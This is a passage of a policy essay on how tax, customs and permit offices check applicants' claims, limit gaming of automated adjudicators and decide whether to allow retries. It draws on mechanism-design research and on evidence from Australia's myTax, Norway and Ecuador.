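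Neither test covered whether the facts were true. If an applicant invents a receipt and the model extracts the amount correctly, the code will still calculate the wrong tax.

### Paying to learn the truth

Checking every fact is expensive, so the office needs to know how much checking it can skip. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who share a risk, such as an insurer and a policyholder. Only the policyholder knows the size of the loss, unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals the truth. Townsend proves that the payment must be the same for every report that isn't audited, because otherwise policyholders would report whichever unaudited loss paid the most.

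A tax office could apply this by giving everyone a flat $500 deduction for work expenses and requiring proof of anything above it. If it let people deduct any amount up to $500 without proof, they would all have a reason to enter $500. The flat deduction gives some people more than they spent, but it removes the reward for lying about small amounts and saves the office from checking them. An insurance deductible works similarly, because the insurer doesn't have to investigate losses below the deductible.

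Even large claims don't all need an audit. Townsend gives an example in which random audits leave one side better off and the other no worse off than guaranteed audits would. A policyholder who stands to lose everything if caught lying will tell the truth even if an audit is likely rather than certain, and each audit that doesn't happen saves money. Harsher penalties allow rarer audits, but with no audits at all, nothing discourages cheating.

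### How often to check

The office can work out roughly how much checking it needs. Suppose it checks each attempt with chance a and fines the applicant F if the claim is false. If it doesn't check, a false claim wins a wrongful approval with chance p, and the approval is worth G. An attempt pays on average when

(1 − a)pG > aF

The left side is the expected gain from slipping through and the right side is the expected fine. To remove the profit, the office has to check at least this share of attempts:

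a = pG/(pG + F)

With G at $5,000, the required share varies widely.

| Chance that an unchecked false claim succeeds | Fine | Share of attempts to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | $1,000 | 71% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 20% |
| 100% | $20,000 | 20% |
| 2% | None | 100% |

An adjudicator that is hard to fool therefore needs far fewer checks than one that accepts half of the claims it reads. Under the strict version of this view, the adjudicator never approves an application on an unchecked claim. This makes p, the chance that an unchecked false claim wins approval, zero. Applicants then gain nothing from false claims even without a fine, but the office has to check every fact behind every approval.

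The last row of the table shows why attempts are so hard to deter when they carry no penalty. If a failed check leads only to a refusal, the applicant loses nothing and can try again. Suppose the office checks 90% of attempts and p is 2%. Each attempt still has a 0.2% chance of a wrongful approval, so an applicant who uses a language model to make a thousand attempts has an 86% chance of at least one. A fine doesn't help if applicants can withdraw as soon as the office asks for proof. Pre-check tools like Toronto's are meant to be risk-free, so the office has to attach its checks and penalties to the formal application that follows.

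The formula also understates the problem when applicants learn from their attempts. Suppose the office checks 10% of attempts, the fine is $1,000, and p rises from 2% on the first attempt to 3% on the second. On average, the first attempt loses $10 and the second gains $35, so an applicant who plans to make both can expect a profit.

Raising the fine lets an office spend less on checks, but it increases the harm to honest applicants when a check is wrong. If a check costs $200 and the office receives 1,000 applications, checking 71% of them costs about $143,000, while a fine of $10,000 cuts the cost of checks to $40,000. If 2% of checks on honest applicants wrongly find a claim false, the average honest applicant loses about $14 under the smaller fine and $40 under the larger one, and the few who are fined under the larger one lose $10,000. An office that wants large fines should probably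 reserve them for claims it can show to be deliberate lies.

### Choosing which proof to demand

Some documents are stronger evidence than a claim that anyone can make but weaker than a fact that an audit always reveals, because some unqualified applicants can produce them and some qualified ones can't. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, model this by making the messages a person can send depend on the truth about that person. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, illustrates the idea with cash, since anyone can claim to have $20 but only someone who has it can put it on the table.

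Green and Laffont's main example has three types of people, which we can turn into three importers who all say their goods come from a low-tariff country.

| Importer | Has a local invoice? | Has factory production records? | Deserves the lower duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels goods made elsewhere | Yes | No | No |
| Buys from a local factory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owns a local factory and ships to itself | No | Yes | Yes |

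Customs sorts all three correctly if it accepts only production records. An invoice is a more natural document for the second importer, since it records the purchase, but accepting invoices would give the relabeller the lower duty too. Customs should therefore require the document that separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones, even if another document fits the applicant's story better.

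Most evidence is less clear-cut than this. In Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, each kind of applicant has some chance of passing each test, and the office chooses which test to give. Suppose qualified owners pass a check of their own photographs 95% of the time, and unqualified owners 60%. For a check of a surveyor's record, the figures are 90% and 10%.

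The surveyor's record can serve honest owners as well as the photographs do, even though the photographs seem more lenient towards them. If the office approved everyone who passed the surveyor's check and a random half of those who failed, it would approve 95% of the qualified owners, the same share as with the photographs, and only 55% of the unqualified, a smaller share than with the photographs. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that when one test can replace another in this way, the office loses nothing by dropping the weaker test. No office would want to grant permits at random, but it could review the people who fail a second time.

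### Forged documents

All of this depends on unqualified applicants being unable to produce the right document, and AI is making that less certain. If the relabeller can generate convincing production records, neither document in the table separates the three importers. An image model can also fake a dated photograph of a wall with a tape measure in it.

Tax offices are already seeing forgeries. ABC Nyheter's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel* (2026) reported on 10 August that Norway's tax authority had uncovered extensive attempts to claim fictitious deductions with false documents made by AI. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens*, the authority had found more than 2 billion kroner in wrong deductions, worth about 440 million in tax, and had reported five people to the police for helping others make such claims. Hole (2026)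 reported in *Skatteetaten gjorde tusenvis av kontroller. Dette avslørte de* that the total had reached about 2.4 billion kroner by December, after several thousand targeted checks. None of these reports gives the share of the money that involved AI-made documents, and many of the deductions may have been ordinary mistakes or lies.

Employers face a similar problem with expense claims. Gaetano (2026) writes in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that AI has become the most common way to fake a receipt, replacing templates from disreputable websites.

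Forgery can defeat even an office that checks everything. Suppose the office examines every document, catches a share d of the forgeries and approves the others. Forging pays when

(1 − d)G > dF

With an approval worth $5,000 and a fine of $1,000, forging pays unless the office catches at least five forgeries in six. With the $20,000 fine considered earlier, catching one in five is enough. Prison adds to the penalty. The Norwegian authority's reports to the police led to an average sentence of more than 12 months last year, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

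Some evidence suggests that forging documents well is still difficult. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of image models and found that they copied the look of identity documents but not the details that forensic checks examine. This is only partly reassuring for a tax office, because the study dates from January and image models have probably improved since. A shop receipt also has far fewer security features than a passport, and the office often sees only a photograph of it.

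*Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces a dataset for detecting AI-generated images of documents. But if applicants can see a detector's verdict, they can probe it like any other adjudicator. A more durable solution is to stop relying on how a document looks. The office can ask the bank, shop or factory for the record, or accept only documents with a digital signature that it can check with the issuer's key. A forger then needs the issuer's help or access to its systems. Some forgers will get that help, since an employer and an employee can agree to report the same false wage.

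### When proof is expensive or doesn't exist

Some facts are easy to confirm. A customs officer can open a box and see whether a tool case has fitted spaces, and the office can reuse the result for later shipments of the same product, with an occasional check that the product hasn't changed. Establishing where goods were made can take far more work. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, can carry out inspections outside the EU, examine digital devices, request banking data and interview people. No office could do that for every declaration. But if an office verifies only the easy facts, applicants can move their false claims to whatever remains unverified, as when firms shift their misreporting to costs that nobody checks.

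Other facts are never recorded, such as a parent's cash payments to a neighbour for childcare, or which days a carpenter uses the family car for work. Permit offices also can't survey a building that doesn't exist yet, so they have to approve a drawing and send an inspector once work begins. Records can be wrong too, and an applicant needs some way to challenge an employer's typing error without being treated as a liar.

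Legal terms can also be unclear, even when the facts are verified. An inspector can measure the hollows in a tool case, but someone still has to decide whether a very shallow hollow counts as a fitted space. Jurayj and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset whose creators had edited the tax rules to make them unambiguous. With unedited rules, a programmer would have to either choose a minimum depth that the law doesn't mention or leave the question to an official.

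Applicants may also have good arguments about what the law means, and a system that never reads their statements will miss them. An official could consider these arguments alongside the fact sheet without accepting any new facts.

The strict view is hardest on honest applicants without papers. If 8% of qualified applicants have lost their receipts or never got any, an office that insists on documents will wrongly refuse 80 of every thousand qualified applicants. It can't simply excuse people who say their papers are missing, because applicants with unfavourable papers would then withhold them and say the same. As Ball and Kattwinkel point out, someone who holds a document can always decline to provide it, and the office can't tell that person from someone who doesn't have it.

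A compromise is to accept signed statements from those 80 people and check some by visit or interview. With a $20,000 fine for lying, checking one in five, or 16 people, is enough, provided the checks reliably expose lies. Applicants with unfavourable papers would then have little to gain from doing the same. But a visit won't reveal whether the parent paid the neighbour, and if the neighbour has moved away, an interview won't either. In such cases the office has to take the parent's word or refuse someone who may well qualify.

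## The case for letting applicants ask, revise and reapply

A parent who can't prove a childcare payment would like to know what other evidence the office accepts, and to try again with it. An open adjudicator makes this easy by publishing its rules, answering questions before people apply, explaining every refusal and reconsidering when an applicant returns with something new. Supporters of this approach accept that giving applicants this recourse will let some of them game the system.

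Part of the argument for letting applicants ask, revise and reapply is about fairness. People have to obey tax and building rules whether or not they understand them, so an office that enforces those rules owes them an explanation. The rest of the argument depends on who comes back after a refusal.

Suppose 1,000 refused applicants want to try again. Each further attempt succeeds 80% of the time for those who qualify and 2% of the time for those who don't.

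| Further attempts allowed | 900 of the 1,000 qualify | 100 of the 1,000 qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 rightful approvals, 2 wrongful | 80 rightful, 18 wrongful |
| 3 | 893 rightful, 6 wrongful | 99 rightful, 53 wrongful |
| 10 | 900 rightful, 18 wrongful | 100 rightful, 165 wrongful |

If most people who return qualify, an office that allows no second try turns away hundreds of qualified people to prevent a handful of wrongful approvals. Three tries bring nearly all of the benefit, so the office can allow retries and still set a generous rate limit. But if most people who return don't qualify, allowing ten tries produces more wrongful approvals than rightful ones. The 2% would also rise if people learned from the office's explanations what to fake.

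Building permits probably look more like the first case. An architect who moves a wall on a plan usually means to build it there, because an inspector can compare the finished building with the approved drawing. The revised plan then describes a different building that complies. Without inspections, it would only be a claim about what will be built. Pre-checks like Toronto's let applicants make these revisions earlier, when moving a wall takes an hour of drawing rather than demolition.

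Advance rulings let a company describe a planned deal to the IRS, or a new product to a customs office, and learn the tax or duty before it commits money. If the answer is bad, the company can restructure the deal or redesign the product. An importer might order tool cases with flat interiors because cases with fitted spaces carry a higher duty. Customs collects less money, but the new cases do belong in the lower category. An office that treated follow-up questions about these changes as attacks would defeat the purpose of the service.

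### When real change is the cheapest way to pass

People can see from an open rule what to change, so its effect depends largely on whether they find it easier to change the facts or to fake them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator can make real effort the best choice. Its example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework.

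The same numbers apply to a city that gives grants for energy-efficient houses. It scores each house on a written energy calculation and on a test of how much air leaks out. Each owner has $10,000 to spend. Every $1,000 of insulation adds two points to both scores. For the same money, a consultant who picks flattering assumptions can add three points to the calculation only, or someone who tapes over the gaps for the day can add three points to the test only.

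| How the owner spends $10,000 | Calculation | Leak test | Result if only the calculation counts | Result if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flattering assumptions | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Tape | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

If only the calculation counts, owners will hire the consultant. If both scores count equally, they will insulate. Faking is the cheaper way to raise either score alone, but insulation raises both at once. Owners will still insulate as long as the calculation has between a third and two-thirds of the weight.

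To match the effect of $1 of insulation, a cheat has to spend about 67 cents on the calculation and 67 cents on the test, or about $1.33 in all. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result implies that some set of weights will make insulation the best choice whenever this total is at least $1. If the total is lower, no set of weights will, and neither will a more complicated formula, as long as better scores never lead to a worse result.

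Language models could push the total below $1. Suppose software tries thousands of combinations of assumptions, and $1,000 now buys ten points on the calculation. Matching $1 of insulation then costs 20 cents on the calculation and 67 cents on the leak test, or 87 cents in total. The city can't fix this by changing the weights, so it has to make one of the scores harder to fake. If it stops announcing the leak test in advance, $1,000 of taping might buy only two points, which raises the total to $1.20. Insulation is then the best choice again if, for example, the test has 90% of the weight.

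Repeated contact also favours real improvement over gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) reports Harris and colleagues' finding that an evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour when improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming does not. The insulation will still be there at next year's test, but the owner will have to put the tape up again.

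Applicants just below the threshold have the most reason to game. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they prefer easy manipulation that might fail to harder improvement that will work, because manipulation is likely to succeed when they are so close to the threshold. An office that explains its refusals could therefore concentrate its checks on people who narrowly failed, then reapplied and scored just above the threshold.

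### Causes and symptoms

The city in this example knows that insulation saves energy, but an office often doesn't know which changes matter. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The company's rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants will add contributions without getting better at the job, and the company's records could look the same in both cases.

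Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average true quality after people respond to f − average true quality before

They say a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. They prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to discover which features cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect.

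A rule can encourage improvement even if it measures only a symptom. A test score doesn't cause learning, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, pupils will study.

Permits and tariffs are easier than hiring because the law defines who qualifies. If the rule requires 1.5 metres between the wall and the lot line, an owner who moves the wall that far satisfies it. The problem comes back when an office tries to predict something, such as which tax returns contain errors. Returns from businesses with bookkeeping software may contain fewer errors because the software prevents them, or because careful people buy it. Rewarding the purchase would reduce errors only in the first case.

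The case for raising the bar is also weaker when applicants can really improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a single score, the best threshold is no lower than the one an office would set if nobody responded to it, and no higher than the one it would set if every response were gaming. The model assumes that people who raise their scores become as likely to qualify as people who had those scores from the start. This is plausible if they raised their scores by taking a training course, but not if they only rewrote a paragraph.

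### What people do after a refusal

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments in which about 1,500 people played small-business owners applying to an AI model for loans. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100. Before applying, participants could spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score. In the first experiment, this worked 44% of the time, and each step up added seven percentage points to the chance of approval. Participants had to apply once and could then apply up to nine more times.

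An attempt to improve raised the expected payout of each remaining application by about 3 coins (0.44 × 0.07 × 100), so it was worth 5 coins to anyone who planned to apply at least twice more. Participants in the first experiment applied between six and seven times on average and tried to improve about four times. Gemalmaz and Yin found no reliable change in how often people improved or reapplied when the model approved one group 20 percentage points less often than the other, although the disadvantaged group usually rated the model less fair.

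These results are mildly encouraging, since people often chose to improve instead of trying their luck again. But the game made improvement easy and gave nobody a way to fake a score, so we can't tell from it how many people would have cheated if they could.

Reapplications can also correct the adjudicator's mistakes. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, point out that a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its early data wrongly suggest that a group never repays, it will refuse everyone in the group and never discover the mistake. In their simulations, where the group usually made up 15% of applicants, retraining the model over 12 rounds did not solve the problem.

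They then simulated a lender that tells each refused applicant what to change, and assumed that everyone follows the advice and reapplies. The table shows the share of the group's applications that the lender approved and how much the advice improved applicants' actual chances of repaying.

| What the lender's model relies on | Approved without advice | Approved with advice | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
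| Two features that affect repayment | 0.0% | 41.6% | 21.7% |
| One that affects repayment and one that doesn't | 0.3% | 35.5% | 12.4% |
| Two features that don't affect repayment | 0.4% | 28.4% | 3.2% |

The advice got many people approved in all three settings, but it made them much better borrowers only when the model relied on causes of repayment. In a more complicated simulation, the advice did harm, with a real improvement of −32%.

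Tax and permit offices, too, rarely learn that a refused applicant qualified unless that person comes back, so an office that discourages reapplications loses some of its best evidence of its mistakes.

### What qualified people pay to pass

Defences against gaming impose costs on people who never meant to cheat. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the social burden. For each qualified applicant, they take the cheapest version of the application that would pass and ask what it would cost to get there:

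social burden = average, over qualified applicants, of the lowest c(x, x′) for which f approves x′

In the earlier example, raising the bar from 50 to 52 increases the social burden from zero to $2,250, if we count equal numbers of applicants with true scores of 50, 51 and 52.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when more promising applications are always harder to produce. Any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the ordinary threshold also places a higher burden on qualified people. They argue that an office should often settle for a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. After a disaster, for instance, an aid organisation can't waste supplies on people who game its rule, but a very strict rule would burden the people who need help.

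The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose two groups are alike except that one pays κ times as much as the other for the same change. The gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden on the group that pays less. If κ is 2, a bar of 52 costs the group that pays less $2,250 on average and the other group $4,500. Someone in the group that pays more with a true score of 50 would have to spend $9,000 to win an approval worth $5,000, and would give up.

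Raising the threshold also widens the gap if qualified people in one group tend to start with lower scores. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The researchers had no data on how hard it is to raise a credit score, so they tried a range of assumptions, and a higher lending threshold widened the gap under all of them.

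Differences in how easily applicants can game a rule also affect who suffers from its mistakes. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models an office that must use one rule for two groups, one of which can game it more easily. In the model, the office's best rule leads it to wrongly approve only applicants from the advantaged group and wrongly deny only applicants from the disadvantaged one.

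Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Take the earlier example in which half of the applicants can add four points to their scores and the other half can add none. With the bar at 50, qualified applicants pass without paying anything. If the office subsidises the second group until it can also add four points, a bar of 54 sorts everyone correctly, so the office adopts it. Qualified people in both groups whose true scores are below 54 then have to pay to pass, and those at 50 spend nearly everything the approval is worth. A free pre-check avoids this problem if it helps people comply with the rule rather than pad their scores.

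Very similar applicants can end up putting in very different amounts of effort. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, consider applicants near the lowest score from which it is still worth trying to reach the approval threshold. Someone just above that score puts in effort worth almost as much as approval itself, while someone just below it makes no effort and is rejected. Choosing the threshold at random would smooth out this difference, but two identical applicants could then get different decisions.

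### Who gives up when applying gets harder

Paperwork, waiting and travel also burden applicants, and some of the best evidence on this comes from closures of US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li reported in 2019 that after a closure, the number of disability recipients in the surrounding area fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%.

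Suppose an area had 1,000 applications and 500 approvals before its office closed. Afterwards it would have 900 applications and 420 approvals. If the closure affected only who applied, 80 of the 100 missing applicants would have been approved, compared with half of all applicants before the closure. Some of the 80 lost approvals may instead reflect people who applied without help and were rejected because of mistakes. Either way, the extra difficulty did not mainly deter people with hopeless claims.

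The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys. A disability claim takes much more work than a tariff question, so the figures won't apply to customs, but they give any office reason to doubt that fees, caps or delays will discourage mainly those who don't qualify.

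### Duties to give reasons

The law often requires an office to explain a refusal, regardless of its views on gaming. Under the EU's customs code, a decision that goes against the applicant must state its grounds and mention the right of appeal. In most cases customs must also send the applicant the grounds before deciding and give them a chance to respond.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice applied this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that the company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is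 much the same information that recourse requires. The right does not cover companies, which make many customs declarations, and member states can restrict it to protect tax collection.

The EU AI Act offers applicants limited protection. It includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for deciding who gets essential public benefits. But the Act's preamble says that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems, and building permits are not on the list of high-risk uses. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. The narrower provisions that matter to a tax or customs office in December 2026 therefore include bans on a few practices, in effect since February 2025,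 and a requirement since August 2026 that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot.

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give prompt notice when they deny a written request and to briefly state the grounds. They can leave out the grounds if the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. An agency therefore has to explain a denial once, but not again each time someone resubmits the same request. City permit offices follow state and local law instead.

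### Rejected electronic tax returns

Quick feedback can help applicants but also weaken their legal position. When Americans file tax returns electronically, software checks each return on arrival. If it finds an error, such as a missing form, it may reject the return with a code that identifies the problem, and the filer can then fix the error and resubmit. This can save the filer trouble and speed up the refund.

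Government inspectors found that the IRS does not offer this chance consistently. *TIGTA Audit Flags Inconsistency in IRS Treatment of E-filed Returns*, a post by the law professor Leslie Book on the blog Procedurally Taxing, quotes their report. The IRS rejected some returns that lacked a form so that the filer could attach it, but accepted others and sent them to an examiner, which delayed the refund.

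Book is more worried about the filing date. The IRS treats an electronic return as filed when it accepts the return, but the legal filing date is when it receives a valid one. Many rejected returns are probably valid despite their errors. Suppose someone files on the last day, misses the rejection message and resubmits a month later. The IRS may charge a late penalty even though the first return met the deadline. It may also use the later date to start the three-year period it generally has to assess more tax. In *Fowler v. Commissioner*, a court held that a rejected return had already started that period.

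The IRS offers some protection by letting a filer whose electronic return is rejected mail a paper one. The paper return counts as on time if it is mailed by the due date or within ten days of the rejection notice, whichever is later. This does little for people who miss the notice or don't know the rule. Book expects a proper solution to require legislation or a significant change in IRS practice.

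When an office builds an automated check into its filing system, the software can turn applicants away without anyone officially refusing them, which leaves them with nothing to appeal. The office could avoid much of this by recording the date of the first submission and letting applicants insist on a formal decision.

### Reasons that don't teach gaming

Clear explanations help dishonest applicants too. An owner who learns that the wall is too close to the lot line can move the wall or change the number on the drawing. Secrecy is a weak defence against this, since rules tend to leak, but the office can control what its explanations contain. Compare three replies to an importer who wants the lower duty on a tool case:

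- "Refused." An honest importer has no idea what to do next.
- "Descriptions that mention fitted spaces usually get the higher duty." This is practically an instruction to leave the spaces out of the description.
- "The higher duty applies to cases with spaces shaped for particular items, and your description lists eight. If the case has no such spaces, send a sample." This gives the rule, the fact that decided the case and the evidence that would change the answer.

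An honest importer can act on the request for a sample, while a dishonest one learns a rule that was already public and can't satisfy it with a language model alone. The dishonest importer could still have a case made specially to submit as the sample, but that costs more than writing a new paragraph and leaves evidence of fraud if customs later opens a shipment.

An office can also leave scores out of its reasons, since they help applicants probe the system but don't show an honest owner which condition the building fails. The office also shouldn't recommend changes that don't affect whether the building meets the rule. Chien and colleagues warn that such advice can burden applicants and enable gaming.

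An adjudicator that applies fixed rules to a sheet of facts can give these reasons easily, because it can name the condition that failed. A language model that decides after reading the whole application can also write a convincing explanation, but the explanation may not match what drove the decision. An applicant could supply exactly the evidence named in the explanation and be refused again. The office can test for this by changing only the fact named in the explanation and running the application again. If the decision stays the same but a change of wording reverses it, the adjudicator needs fixing before the office worries about what its explanations reveal.

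This approach doesn't work for facts that nobody can check, such as cash that a parent paid to a neighbour. If the office explains that a claim failed because the parent didn't say the payment was for childcare, the next parent will know what to say. The office can't keep the condition secret, because honest parents need to know it too, so it has to rely on signed statements and fines.

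## Do applicants search for what will pass? Evidence from tax, customs and patents

Whether an office should welcome second tries depends partly on how people use them. To show that applicants probe, a researcher would need to see the same applicant make several attempts, change each one in response to the last answer, and finish with a claim that passes but isn't true. No study seems to have shown all of this together. The closest real case is myTax, the Australian online tax return that warns people about unusual claims before they lodge.

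### How myTax decides when to warn

People who use myTax fill in their own return and tick a declaration box to lodge it. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Nudge messaging using real-time analytics at tax time*, ticking the box triggers models that compare the person's claims with those of people with similar incomes and occupations. If a claim looks abnormal, the person sees a prompt to check it.

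One of the methods, nearest-neighbour analysis, compares a filer's claim with those of the most similar filers. Suppose the five electricians most like a new filer claimed $250, $300, $320, $350 and $380 for work clothing. Their average is $320, so a claim of $1,000 would stand out. The system also uses neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and has separate models to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong and how much the error would matter. The Australian Taxation Office's *ATO AI transparency statement* (2025) adds that the system may also compare a claim with the filer's own earlier years. The message the filer sees does not itself reject the claim.

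This would be convenient for someone who wanted to probe, because the feedback arrives instantly, before they have lodged anything, and another attempt takes a few clicks.

The comparison also has a built-in weakness. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) notes that nearest-neighbour analysis assumes the average person in a group complies with the law. Suppose ten similar people each have $300 of real expenses, and the system warns anyone who claims more than one and a half times the group's average. If everyone is honest, the limit is $450. If three of the ten find the limit each year and claim exactly that, and the system recalculates from the claims it receives, the average rises to $345 and the limit to about $518. Over the following years, the limit rises towards $573. The tax office's real models are more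 complicated, but any system that learns from unchecked returns can come to treat overclaiming as normal.

### What the official figures count

In 2020 the Australian Taxation Office sent these warnings to nearly 340,000 people, about 7.5% of myTax users, and estimated that their changes were worth around A$37 million in revenue. For 2023–24 returns, the Australian Public Service Commission reports more than 712,000 warnings and an estimated A$92.6 million of revenue protected, or about A$130 per warning.

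The tax office also ran a randomised trial. People who received a message were 2.5 times as likely to review their return as people who didn't, and three times as likely to change it. This is good evidence that the messages affect what people enter, but the ratio doesn't show how many people changed their return. A threefold increase could be from 4% to 12% or from 20% to 60%.

A bigger problem is that a lower claim isn't necessarily more accurate. Take three people who each pay tax at 30%, enter $1,000 for work expenses, see a warning and lower the claim to $600.

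| Real expenses | Extra tax after the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $120 | Corrected a mistake and now pays the right tax |
| $250 | $120 | Still overclaims by $350 and underpays by $105 |
| $1,000 | $120 | Gave up a valid deduction and overpays by $120 |

An estimate based on how much people lowered their claims would put the protected revenue here at $360, but only the first person ended up paying the right amount. The second person got a false claim past the warning, and the third suffered something like a wrongful denial.

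### What the accountants suspect

Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, suggested in a submission to parliament that some people keep lowering a claim until a warning in myTax disappears, according to iTnews' *Are users 'gaming' myTax to get bigger deductions?* At a hearing in July 2017, Michael Croker of the same body described someone who enters $1,000 for work boots, gets a warning, and then tries $800 and $600.

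The House of Representatives Standing Committee on Tax and Revenue's *Taxpayer Engagement with the Tax System* (2018) calls the behaviour "gaming" and cites it as a reason for some caution about such prompts, but gives no figures on how many people do it. The warnings had started only in 2016, so the accountants had seen one tax season of them. Their profession also competes with myTax, since about three-quarters of individual taxpayers used an agent. Their claim is still a suspicion, though it may well be right, because accountants hear how people really fill in their returns.

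The innocent explanation is also plausible, because people make a lot of mistakes on tax returns. The Australian Taxation Office's *Over 595,000 tax returns adjusted as ATO warns against early lodgment* (2026) reports the office corrected more than 140,000 individual returns in 2024–25 for discrepancies in items such as wages, interest and dividends. People who lodged before the office had filled in the data it already held, most of whom were probably just in a hurry, were more than twice as likely to have their returns amended.

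### How logs and audits could settle it

The tax office could learn much more from a log of what each person entered and when. Several patterns would point towards a search:

- The claim falls in round steps, such as $1,000, $800 and $600, and stops at the first amount that draws no warning. Someone correcting a mistake is more likely to jump straight to an odd figure such as $287.40.
- The person raises the claim again after it passes, perhaps to $700, to see how much room is left.
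- The person takes $400 off the work boots and adds $400 to another deduction.

No single pattern proves gaming, because an honest person without receipts may estimate in round numbers, and someone who raises a claim may have found another receipt. The office would therefore need to audit random samples of people who lowered their claims in one step and people who did so in several. If the second group overclaims much more often, lowering a claim in several steps is a useful sign of gaming.

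Existing audits can't show whether applicants search for what will pass. The audit office reports that reviewers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of the cases closed under one of the tax office's work-expense models, and in 99.60% under another. But these models select returns that already look risky, and the published rates don't show which people had seen a warning. The models that select returns for review also use variants of the nearest-neighbour method, so someone who lowers a claim until the warning stops may be making an audit less likely too. If so, the audit statistics would be least likely to include the people who search most successfully.

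The office could also test whether filers search for the hidden limit by varying it. Suppose it sets the limit at $650 for a random half of filers and $550 for the rest, then compares only people whose first entry was above $650. All of them see a warning, and the two groups should have similar receipts. If their final claims are similar, they are probably basing them on their receipts. If the group with the lower limit finishes about $100 lower, many people are basing their claims on the limit.

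National totals are a poor substitute. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, describes a study of deductions for the cost of managing one's tax affairs. Between 2003 and 2021, the average claim rose 84% after inflation among people filing electronically, compared with 18% among people using agents. But the share of electronic filers who claimed this deduction fell from 13.1% to 5.4%. If people with small costs were the ones who stopped, the average would rise without anyone exaggerating. The researchers don't conclude that these filers broke the rules. The warnings also didn't exist for most of those years.

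### Ecuador's missing revenue

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) has better evidence of false reporting, from companies in Ecuador. The country's tax authority had begun to collect digital records of companies' sales from sources such as their customers, credit card companies and customs. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices about old returns that showed less revenue than these records did, and asked the companies to file corrected returns. The study compared each company's return before and after the notice.

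The notices about 2008 returns stated only that the company had reported too little. Those about 2009 and 2010 also gave the authority's figure.

| | 2008 returns | 2009 returns | 2010 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 3,136 | 2,221 | 2,636 |
| Notice gave the figure? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies that amended their return | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| Amending companies that matched the figure exactly | 6% | 39% | 35% |

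Most companies didn't respond. Some never got the email, but many probably guessed that nothing would happen to them. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority had to deliver a written notice in person before it could prosecute a company for failing to amend, and it could rarely afford to do so.

Companies that did raise their reported revenue added 93 cents for each missing dollar when they knew the figure, and 36 cents when they didn't. They also reported 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue, so their reported profit barely rose.

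The study's sample notice is for a company that declared $190,500 of revenue when the authority's records showed $255,300. At the average rates, it would add about $60,100 of revenue and $57,700 of costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,400. Companies in Ecuador gave 15% of their profit to employees and paid 25% tax on the rest, so the authority would collect about $510. If the company had declared all the missing revenue and left its costs alone, it would have owed almost $13,800. Across all the companies that amended, the notices brought in about $2 million instead of a possible $23 million.

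Some of the added costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a company hiding revenue may also leave out some genuine costs, because a small company with a normal profit rate attracts less attention than a large one with a very low rate. If the company then has to admit to the revenue, it has good reason to report those costs too.

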